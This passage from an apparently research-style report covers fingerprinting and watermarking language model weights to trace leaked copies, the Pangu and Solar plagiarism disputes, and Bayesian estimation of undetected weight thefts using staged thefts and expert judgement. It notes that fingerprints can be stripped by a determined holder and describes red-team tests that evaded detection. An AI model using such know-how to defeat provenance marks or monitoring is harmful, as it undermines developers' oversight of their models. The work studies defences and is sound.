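Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, address the problem that a model may answer the same question differently each time. They ask the suspect model ordinary questions, then calculate how much probability the original model and three unrelated reference models each assign to every word of the replies. If the replies fit the original much better than the reference models, the suspect is probably a descendant of the original.

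Yang and colleagues tested six original models with up to about 20 billion weights, on suspect models that included fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions. At a false positive rate of 3%, the method detected 54% of the descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, all of those of Qwen2.5 7B, and 87% to 93% of those of the other four. Quantised copies stayed close to the original, while fine-tuned and merged ones were harder to recognise. They recommend the method as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof". That is sensible, because a 3% false positive rate would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million unrelated models.

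### Secret questions and answers

A developer can make a match more specific by training a secret response into the model before anyone steals it. In the simplest version, the developer fine-tunes the model to give a particular answer to a meaningless phrase. An unrelated model would be unlikely to give that answer. Some researchers call such marks fingerprints, and others call them watermarks.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a secret key that never becomes part of the model, so a thief who has all the weights still doesn't have the key. The key determines how a small separate program scrambles ordinary sentences, and the developer trains the model to unscramble them. To test a suspected copy, someone with the program gives the copy a scrambled sentence and checks whether the reply resembles the original.

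The method identified marked models 100% of the time in tests on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights. The paper also reports results for four models after fine-tuning on 52,000 new examples, and the method still identified them 100% of the time. Wrong keys never worked, even one that was almost right. However, the published false-alarm tests used wrong keys and unmarked versions of the same models, so they don't establish how often the method would wrongly flag a model among a million unrelated ones.

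*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) marks a model by training it on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. A tester gives the suspect model the first half of a text and compares its continuation with the original second half. The paper reports a "success rate" of 100% for freshly marked models. This figure is an AUC, so guessing would score about 50%, and an unmarked model scored 55%. After fine-tuning, marked models scored between 62% and 100%, and the lowest score is hardly better than the unmarked model's. In a test on one model, the score stayed near 100% after merging.

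In the same experiments, fine-tuning cut the success rate of an older kind of secret phrase to 0% on both Llama models. But Xiong and colleagues found that a version of the same older method still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning on one of the same data sets. The two teams probably planted the phrase in different ways, so a survival rate from one paper may not hold for another developer's model. There are no published results for any of the four methods I described in detail on a model with a trillion weights.

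Marks also survive accidental damage more easily than deliberate removal. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a determined holder of a model could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes. So a failed match is weak evidence that a model is unrelated, especially if the suspected thief is a government with skilled researchers. An employee who posts a model on impulse is much less likely to have removed the mark.

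A secret also has to be on record before the dispute, because anyone who tries enough questions can find some on which two unrelated models happen to agree, then present them as a planted mark. Xiong and colleagues propose that an independent authority issue the key and choose the test sentences. A developer could also deposit its secret questions with a third party on the day it marks the model.

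### Tracing a copy to its recipient

If every recipient gets the same mark, a match shows whose model leaked but not who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes these problems and notes that tracing a recipient requires a different identifier in each copy. Suppose a company sends a research model to ten universities and trains a different set of secret answers into each copy. If one copy appears online, the company can test it for all ten sets to see which one it contains.

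The simple version can fail if several recipients work together. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that basic marks identified a single leaker about as well as a more elaborate method, but failed to identify the culprits when recipients combined their copies. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by using many more marks and assigning them at random, so that recipients share some of them. Each copy has a 24.3% chance of getting each of 2,048 possible marks, which gives it about 500. That was enough for near-perfect detection when three recipients combined their copies.

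To trace a copy, the developer tests it for every mark and gives each recipient a point for each working mark assigned to that recipient. If the copy comes from a single recipient and all its marks still work, that recipient scores about 500. Any other recipient would share about 24.3% of those marks by chance and score about 121. The gap is large enough that the developer can still identify the source if some marks fail.

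Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked. The recipient may have posted it, or a hacker may have stolen it from them. In the miqu case, a mark of this kind could have pointed to Mistral's customer but not to the employee who leaked the model. The mark also wouldn't help if an employee took the developer's master copy, which hundreds of colleagues may share.

### False alarms in a mass scan

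A developer could search for stolen copies by putting its secret questions to every publicly available model. Suppose it has 16 secret questions, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each secret answer, and the developer flags any model that gives at least four. If the 16 results are independent, the chance of flagging an unrelated model is:

P(at least 4 matches) = Σ C(16, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(16−*k*), for *k* from 4 to 16, ≈ 0.0000165

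Here C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 16. The false positive rate is about 1.65 in 100,000, so a scan of a million unrelated models would produce 16 or 17 false alarms.

Bayes' rule shows how much a match proves. It combines the chance that the model is a copy before the test, P(copy), with the chance of a match for copies and for unrelated models:

P(copy | match) = P(copy) × P(match | copy) / [P(copy) × P(match | copy) + P(unrelated) × P(match | unrelated)]

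Suppose one of the million models is a stolen copy, and fine-tuning has damaged its marks so that each secret answer appears only half the time. The copy still has a 98.9% chance of giving at least four secret answers. But it is one of 17 or 18 flagged models, so each of them has only about a 6% chance of being the copy. If the developer instead tested one model it already thought had a 10% chance of being stolen, the same result would raise that chance to more than 99.9%.

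Requiring more matches helps a mass scan considerably:

| Matches required | False alarms per million unrelated models | Chance of flagging the damaged copy | Chance that a flagged model is the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.5 | 98.9% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 96.2% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.007 | 89.5% | 99% |

Requiring six matches lowers the detection rate by about nine percentage points but eliminates nearly all false alarms. Alternatively, the developer could require only four matches at first and then retest the flagged models with new questions.

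All these figures depend on the independence assumption, which could easily fail. Suppose 1,000 of the million unrelated models have learned from similar data and give each secret answer 25% of the time. The average chance of a match across all unrelated models is still only about 1%. But each of these 1,000 models has a 60% chance of giving at least four secret answers, so they add about 600 false alarms to the original 16 or 17. A second set of questions might not remove them, because the same models could give many of those secret answers too.

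The 1% is also an assumption, and it is far too low for some methods. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the lowest average match rate for unrelated models was 10%. At that rate, a test with 16 questions and a threshold of four would flag 6.8% of unrelated models, or about 68,000 in a million. A developer should therefore try its questions on many unrelated models before setting a threshold.

### Two disputed accusations

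Even with both files available, people can disagree about whether one model comes from another. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. If the accusation were true, Huawei would have misrepresented the model as its own work, but this would not have been a leak, because Alibaba had published Qwen.

To support the accusation, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated how widely the values were spread in four groups of weights from each layer of a model. They then checked whether the spread rose and fell in the same way from layer to layer in Pangu and Qwen. The average correlation between the two was 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The pattern also persisted in models that others had openly built on existing ones, including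 a Qwen model converted to the same general design as Pangu.

Other evidence included a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. A former employee also claimed that Huawei had reused parts of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei's laboratory replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the usual standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse published code without reusing the weights.

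*Who Built This Model?* (2026) later found that this measurement gives high scores even to models with separate origins, while two other weight measures stay near zero for the same pairs. Known descendants in that study scored at least 0.997, well above Pangu's 0.927, though HonestAGI could answer that Pangu had undergone far more additional training, which might lower the score. In tests by Yang and colleagues, however, the measurement detected 83% to 92% of descendants at a false positive rate of 3%. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Huawei, but neither it nor the copyright notice proves that Huawei copied the weights.

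A similar accusation in South Korea took three days to resolve. On 1 January 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the company Upstage, came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity in some LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of signals inside a model. The next day, Upstage held a public session and disclosed its training records. Digital Today reported that these included logs and checkpoints. The accuser apologised on 3 January.

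Sionic AI then explained the mistake in a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so its original measure gives almost any two models a high score. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a similarity of 98.7%, although one rises where the other falls. After Sionic AI subtracted the average from each list of weights, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01. A model built on GLM scored about 1.0, and an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02. Testing the original measure on an unrelated model first would have prevented the accusation.

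Upstage's training records also showed the model developing from the beginning, which a similarity score couldn't show. Developers therefore have another reason to keep their logs and checkpoints, in case they need to rebut a false accusation.

### Copies that nobody can test

A mark can identify a copy only if investigators can find and test the copy. If the thief posts the file, investigators can use every method described above. If the thief offers the model as a public service, investigators can use only its answers, which the thief can limit or alter. If the thief keeps the model on a private server, investigators can't test it at all.

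Marks are therefore more useful for tracing a known copy to its source than for finding unknown copies. In the earlier invented example, the detection probability was 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12%, where 0.8 was the chance that someone links a noticed trace to its source. If marks made that link certain, the probability would rise only to 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 15%. Regular scans could also raise the share of posted copies that people notice, but they would not find private ones.

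Scans could help most in finding posted copies of deliberately misaligned research models. A scan with the right secret questions could detect a mark planted in a research variant of Llama, even if ordinary users couldn't tell it from other variants. Without that mark, a test for natural patterns would probably also flag many legitimate related models.

Marking these models seems to take little computing time. Xiong and colleagues marked a model with 13 billion weights in about five minutes on one AI chip. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 27 minutes, and 56 such models, the number in *AuditBench*, would take about 25 hours. A model that large needs more than one chip, so the number of chip-hours would be higher. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate marks without training each one separately. Its marks survived quantisation,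 and most survived fine-tuning.

Testing would take more work, because every suspect model would have to answer 16 questions for each of 56 variants, or 896 in total. If four matches are enough to flag a model, false alarms would rise from 16 or 17 per million unrelated models to about 926. Requiring six matches would keep the rate below one per million. A developer could avoid most of this testing by training one shared mark into all its research models and checking for individual marks only in models that match it.

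The larger drawback of marking may be its effect on the research. The *iSeal* method lowered scores on a standard set of language tests by one to nine percentage points, depending on the model. A secret answer is also a hidden behaviour, so researchers might find the mark instead of the trait they are studying. They could avoid this by experimenting on unmarked models and marking only the copies they send to partners, but a thief who broke into the laboratory could then take an unmarked one.

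Marking every copy that leaves the laboratory seems worthwhile, since a partner's leak may leave nothing unusual in the developer's records. The case for marking models that stay inside is weaker. Suppose thieves take ten of them, post two, offer one as a public service and use seven in private. Perfect marks and constant scanning would identify at most three. Access logs and decoy files could expose some of the other seven thefts, so a laboratory that can't afford everything should pay for logs and decoys before marks and scanning.

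## How can a leak rate be estimated when few or no leaks are known?

When few or no leaks are known, an analyst can estimate the leak rate only by getting the detection probability, *p*, from a source other than the count of known leaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Two leaks are known, LLaMA and miqu, but people with permission to hold the files apparently passed them on.

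The invented example of two known leaks in 100 developer-years illustrates the available methods. Suppose an analyst follows ten developers for ten years, and they tell her in confidence about every leak they notice. The developers found both leaks in their own logs, and neither thief seems to have posted the file. Here *p* is the chance that a developer notices a private copy.

### Staged thefts

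The most direct way to measure *p* is to stage thefts and count how many anyone notices. An authorised team copies a harmless file as a thief would copy a model. The file could contain random numbers in the same format and size as a real checkpoint. It should be in the same storage as the real ones, with the same logging, and carry a mark that identifies it as a test once someone has raised the alarm. The staff who watch for alarms must not know when the test will happen. The team must also decide beforehand what counts as noticing and how long to wait, say 90 days.

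Suppose the team stages two thefts at each of the ten developers, and the developers notice three of the 20. The analyst starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the tests. After three detections and 17 misses, her beliefs about *p* follow a beta distribution with parameters 3 + 1 = 4 and 17 + 1 = 18. Its mean is 4/22, or about 0.18, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.054 and 0.36.

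Dividing the observed rate of 0.02 by 0.18 gives a corrected rate of 0.11 leaks per developer-year. The two ends of the interval for *p* give rates of 0.37 and 0.055. More tests would narrow that interval. If developers noticed 30 of 200 staged thefts, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.21.

No AI developer appears to have published results from tests like these. Hospitals have used a similar method for infectious diseases, and their results show how much the design of the test matters. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills at emergency departments and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. An actor arrived with a cough and an apparently infected eye, reported a fever, and said they had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Staff were supposed to suspect avian influenza.

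The detection rate in these drills depends on what one counts as detection:

| What staff did | Share of drills |
|---|---|
| Asked about symptoms on arrival | 93% |
| Recognised a risk of avian influenza | 63% |
| Gave the actor a mask and an isolation room | 60% |
| Notified the health department or decided to | 49% |
| Asked on arrival about contact with sick or dead animals | 10% |

Even the 63% is probably too high for real patients. The actors told the clinician about the duck whether or not anyone asked, but a real patient might not think to mention it. The hospitals and clinics had also volunteered, and their coordinators received a handout on avian influenza before the drill.

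The scenario also affects the result. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports 95 earlier drills in New York City, in which the actors had symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, a severe respiratory disease. Emergency departments masked and isolated the actor in 78% of those drills, compared with 55% of the emergency department drills in 2026, when the actor hadn't travelled. Some of the hospitals were different, so the scenario may not explain the whole difference. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) found that community health centres succeeded in 49 of 50 drills, but a mask or a referral to the medical team was enough to count as success.

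Security teams run similar tests on computer networks. In 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simulated attacks that used nearly identical methods on two organisations. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one organisation never noticed the attack, while the other, a water utility, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Twenty staged thefts at a single AI developer could therefore be a very poor guide to how often the other nine would notice a theft.

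The organisation that failed had received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If the test had been scored by counting alerts, it would have been recorded as a success. The utility's result is also ambiguous, because the testers eventually took full control of its network and reached every employee's email. Similarly, a developer could stop the first stage of an intrusion and still miss the copying of a model.

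In an earlier CISA test, the testers stayed inside a federal agency's network for five months and then had to tell its security staff about the breach themselves, as ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws on 13 simulated attacks on British financial firms, lists trouble detecting the removal of data among the weaknesses that testers exploited.

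The largest set of tests comes from the security firm Picus, which analysed 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' networks in the first half of 2026. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that logs captured 58% of the attacks, but only 14% raised an alert. The customers' defences blocked only 7% of attempts to send data out, according to SecurityBrief US. Picus sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise gaps.

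An analyst can't use 14% directly as *p* for stolen weights, despite the very large number of tests. A real theft usually takes several actions, each of which might raise an alert. With five independent actions, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. But one blind spot could hide all five actions, and staff may ignore an alert.

Staged thefts measure *p* only for leaks that resemble them. Suppose the team sent the file over the network in ten of the 20 tests and used a portable drive in the other ten. Developers noticed three of the network copies and none of the drive copies. If real thieves use the two routes equally often, *p* is about 0.15. If nine thieves in ten use a drive, *p* is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, and two known leaks imply a rate of 0.67 per developer-year instead of 0.13. The tests can't show how often real thieves use each route.

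Some kinds of leak are hard to simulate in a test. A research partner who passes on a model never touches the developer's network, and a government's best hackers may use methods that the testers don't know. An analyst should report the result of each kind of test separately and list the kinds of leak that nobody has tested.

### What silence is worth

Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar problem when a country has to show that its herds are free of a disease in order to trade cattle. They can't test every animal with perfect accuracy, so they have to estimate how likely it is that the disease is present but undetected. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe this as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

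The calculation starts by assuming that the disease is present in at least a certain share of animals, π. If a test detects an infected animal with probability *s*, the chance that *n* tests find at least one case is:

1 − (1 − π × *s*)^*n*

If 1% of animals are infected and the test detects 90% of infected animals, 300 tests have a 93% chance of finding the disease, so a clean result is good evidence that the disease is absent. Assuming 1% is reasonable for a contagious disease, which would probably spread that far if it were present. If only one animal in 10,000 were infected, the same 300 tests would have a 2.7% chance of finding it. A stolen model that sits on one private server is more like the second case.

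Countries usually have several sources of evidence about whether a disease is present, such as blood surveys, slaughterhouse inspections and reports from farmers. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) shows how to combine them. The method estimates each source's sensitivity, the chance that it would reveal the disease if it were present, then calculates the sensitivity of the whole system.

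The same approach can be applied to a stolen model. Say a developer's own records have a 20% chance of revealing a theft, scans of public websites have a 10% chance, and reports from informants or from victims of attacks have a 5% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals the theft is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.316

Suppose the analyst thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a leak. If all three sources are silent, Bayes' rule gives:

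(0.10 × 0.684) / (0.10 × 0.684 + 0.90) ≈ 0.071

So the lack of evidence from three separate sources lowers the probability of a leak only from 10% to about 7%.

Even this is too optimistic if the thief uses the model privately, because public scans then find nothing and no victim reports an attack. The table shows what happens as these sensitivities fall to zero. In the last row, the copy came from a research partner whose computers the developer can't monitor.

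| Kind of leak | Records | Public scans | Outside reports | Combined | Probability of a leak after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average leak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.316 | 7.1% |
| Private use | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.2% |
| Private use, copied from a partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Waiting longer doesn't remove this problem. Suppose half of the original 10% probability came from leaks that none of the sources could ever reveal. If no source ever revealed a leak, the analyst could rule out the other half, but the probability of a leak would still be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3%.

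New leaks can also occur while the analyst waits. The veterinary method allows for this by adding a chance that the disease has entered the country since the last calculation. If the chance of a new theft is 3% a year, the 7.1% rises to about 9.9% by the end of the next year, before accounting for that year's silence. Each year of silence therefore does little more than offset the risk added during that year.

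The method also assumes that every possible false alarm has been resolved. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies the method to a fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway. It requires that every final result be negative and that investigators follow up any positive result that could be false. A developer that wrongly dismisses an alarm would meet neither condition, but its record would still show only negative results. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a security test and then let the agents' activity continue.

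Another weak point is the assumption that the sources detect thefts independently. If public scans and outside reports revealed only thefts that the developer's records would also reveal, the combined sensitivity would be 0.2 instead of 0.316. Martin and colleagues include ways to correct for such overlaps, but an analyst can correct only for the overlaps they know about.

The sensitivities often come from experts. Meletis and colleagues point out that an error in such an estimate can be impossible to detect. A missed infection is compatible with any sensitivity below 100%. Similarly, if a developer claims its monitoring would catch 95% of thefts and then misses one, the miss doesn't disprove the claim. This is a good reason to test the monitoring with staged thefts before relying on the claim.

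The wording of European law reflects these limits. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that since 2013 the EU has recognised countries as having a "negligible risk" of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, instead of calling them free of it. Similarly, a developer that has found no sign of theft would do better to publish a probability of theft than to claim that none occurred.

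### Uncertain λ and *p*

Both methods leave *p* uncertain, and it is a mistake to replace its range of values with the average. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, its average is 0.2, which gives a corrected rate of 0.10 for two leaks in 100 developer-years. But the rate is 0.40 if *p* is 0.05 and about 0.057 if *p* is 0.35. These two rates average 0.23, more than twice the rate calculated from the average *p*.

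The difference arises because the analyst divides by *p*. Lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.05 quadruples the corrected rate, but raising it by the same amount, to 0.35, reduces the rate by less than half. The possibility of very poor detection therefore affects the average far more than the possibility of good detection.

The staged thefts show the same effect on a smaller scale. For a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 18, the average of 1/*p* is (4 + 18 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 7, so the average corrected rate is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, compared with 0.11 when the analyst divides by the average *p*.

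A full Bayesian model also treats λ as uncertain, so it needs priors for both λ and *p*. The 0.23 and the 0.14 both follow from a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of λ, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1. With that prior, the two known leaks don't change the analyst's beliefs about *p*. For the staged thefts, the 95% interval for λ is 0.012 to 0.51, which accounts for both the uncertainty in *p* and chance in the number of known leaks.

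The estimate of λ depends on the prior chosen for it. The table shows the average estimate for three priors, with *p* still equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The first and last priors are exponential distributions, which give more weight to low rates than to high ones.

| Prior for λ | 2 known leaks in 100 developer-years | 20 known leaks in 1,000 developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
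| Equal weight to each tenfold range | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

An analyst who expected few leaks concludes that *p* is probably 0.35 and the leak rate is low, while one who expected many concludes that *p* is probably 0.05 and the rate is high. Ten times as much data barely reduces their disagreement, because it only confirms that λ × *p* is about 0.02, which both already accept.

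More years without a known leak have the same limitation. If there are no known leaks in 100 developer-years, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate, 3/(*pT*), is 0.60 when *p* is 0.05 and 0.086 when *p* is 0.35. After 1,000 developer-years without a known leak, both bounds are a tenth as large, but the first is still seven times the second. A long period without known leaks also raises the estimated probability that detection is poor. With the first prior in the table, the probability that *p* is 0.05 rises from 50% to 75% after 100 such developer-years and to 86% after 1,000.

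Staged thefts could resolve this disagreement much faster than more counting, which couldn't resolve it even after 900 more developer-years. If developers noticed one of 20 staged thefts, the chance that *p* was 0.05 rather than 0.35 would be more than 99%. If they noticed seven, the chance that it was 0.35 would be at least as high. Three would fit neither value well and would suggest that *p* lies between them.

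Researchers who correct counts in other fields usually have outside evidence of this kind. The Brazilian tuberculosis study, *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, based its prior on World Health Organization estimates that the country detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in three successive years. Stoner, Economou and Drummond then simulated the effect of a wrong prior. Their results suggest that if they had used the WHO figures unchanged, their 95% intervals would have started to miss the true values too often once actual detection fell outside roughly 82% to 92%, so they widened the prior. Nobody has estimates nearly as good for stolen weights, so a narrow prior for *p* would be very hard to justify.

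*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) uses outside information about both the true rate of assault and the chance that an assault is reported. Crime researchers can get such information by asking people whether they have been victims, but a survey of AI developers could reveal only the thefts they had noticed.

The tuberculosis study also found that a few complete counts reduce the uncertainty more than a stronger prior does. For AI weights, the nearest equivalent would be the count from a developer whose records are good enough to reveal almost every theft. If that developer had one leak in 20 years, the analyst could estimate λ without a large correction for undetected leaks. But such a developer probably also has better security, so its leak rate is likely to be lower than other developers' rates.

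### Expert judgement

When tests are impossible or too expensive, an analyst can ask experts to estimate *p*. In a structured version, each expert gives a low, a most likely and a high value, with reasons. The experts then see one another's reasons and may revise their values before the analyst combines them. They may find it easier to estimate each of the five steps from a leak to a count than to estimate *p* as a whole.

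Researchers already use expert estimates for other AI risks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malware with help from models of varying capability. The method gives less weight to estimates that the experts disagree on. This is sensible if disagreement reflects guesswork, but experts can also agree because they have all read the same report.

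Experts can at least catch some errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the research team replaced three of its own estimates with false ones and rewrote the reasons to match. The team then gave the whole scenario to an expert, who knew only that it might contain false values. In all three cases, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three numbers, and it showed agreement with the team's estimates, which could themselves be wrong.

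*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses in expert estimates, based partly on a workshop with 22 specialists. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough. Experts also struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to calibrate on, as with stolen weights. Weather forecasters can calibrate because they learn the next day whether it rained, but someone who estimates that developers notice 30% of thefts may never learn whether that figure was right.

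Splitting *p* into steps is difficult because the steps may be related. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. With five steps, ten pairs could be related. For example, a developer that spends little on logs may also be slow to investigate and reluctant to disclose. An expert should therefore estimate each step only for the leaks that got through the previous one, with separate estimates for careful and careless developers.

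Some researchers use AI models as simulated experts because they are cheap and always available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the model making the estimate is the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. A model's estimate of *p* also can't draw on unpublished evidence about thefts that isn't in its training data, and it is likely to repeat what people have already written, including their guesses.

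Analysts can make expert estimates easier to check by asking how many of 20 staged thefts a particular developer would notice, instead of asking for *p* directly. An expert who believes that *p* is 0.05 should expect about one, and an expert who believes it is 0.35 should expect about seven. Analysts can then run the tests and give more weight to the experts whose predictions were closer. Until the tests are run, analysts should calculate the leak rate separately for each expert, because averaging the experts' values of *p* first would repeat the error described above.

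### Can a correction produce any number one likes?

A sceptic could object that dividing by *p* lets an analyst reach any conclusion. With two known leaks in 100 developer-years, a *p* of 0.5 gives 0.04 leaks per developer per year, while a *p* of 0.01 gives 2. Someone who wants to alarm the public, or a company that wants to reassure it, can choose a *p* that produces the rate they want.

The objection is correct about any single corrected number given without evidence for *p*. But leaving the count uncorrected also assumes a value for *p*, namely 1, which almost nobody would defend for private copies. Publishing 0.02 as the leak rate therefore requires a stronger assumption than publishing a range.

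A better answer is to publish the range of *p*, the evidence for it and the leak rate at several points along it. Readers who disagree about *p* can then see the leak rate for the value they prefer. The analyst can also choose the range before seeing the count, or have someone without a stake in the result choose it, so that nobody can adjust *p* to get the desired answer.

Often the decision is the same across most of the range. Suppose a new security measure is worth its cost if the leak rate is above 0.05 per developer-year. With two known leaks, the corrected rate is above 0.05 for every *p* below 0.4, which includes the whole interval from the staged thefts. If we also allow for random variation in the number of known leaks, the probability that the true rate is above 0.05 is about 77%. That may be enough to justify the measure, even though the rate is very uncertain. Jackson and colleagues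 similarly argue that a rough or directional estimate can be adequate for choosing between protective measures, while enforcing a risk threshold may require a cautious upper bound.

Posted and private leaks need separate estimates. In the running example, developers found both leaks in their own logs. If the thieves had posted both files instead, *p* for those leaks would be close to 1 and the rate of posted leaks would be about 0.02. With no known private leaks and a *p* of 0.2, the data would be consistent with a private rate of up to 0.15. Using a *p* of 0.2 for the two posted leaks would give a rate of 0.10, which is not a valid estimate for either kind. The distinction matters for real leaks because LLaMA and miqu were both posted.

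Finally, an analyst should say in advance what evidence would change the estimate. If neither the result of a staged theft nor a newly discovered leak could change it, a sceptic is right to ignore it.

### A reporting template

The template below applies these replies to the running example. It uses the staged thefts as evidence for *p*, gives equal weight to each tenfold range of λ, and assumes that almost all posted leaks become known.

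| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a leak | Unauthorised copying of an unpublished model's weights |
| Who is counting | An analyst whom developers tell in confidence about every leak they notice |
| Time at risk | 10 developers for 10 years, or 100 developer-years |
| Known leaks | 2 private, 0 posted |
| Uncorrected rate | 0.02 per developer-year |
| Evidence for *p* | Developers noticed 3 of 20 staged thefts within 90 days |
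| *p* for private leaks | Mean 0.18, 95% interval 0.054 to 0.36 |
| Corrected rate, private leaks | 0.14 per developer-year, 95% interval 0.012 to 0.51 |
| Rate at other values of *p* | 0.40 if *p* is 0.05, 0.10 if it is 0.2, 0.057 if it is 0.35 |
| Rate of posted leaks | Below 0.03 per developer-year (95% upper bound) |
| Not measured | Copies passed on by partners, and methods of theft that the testers didn't try |
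| What would change the estimate | If developers notice 7 of the next 20 staged thefts, the private rate falls to 0.08. If they notice none, it rises to 0.27. |
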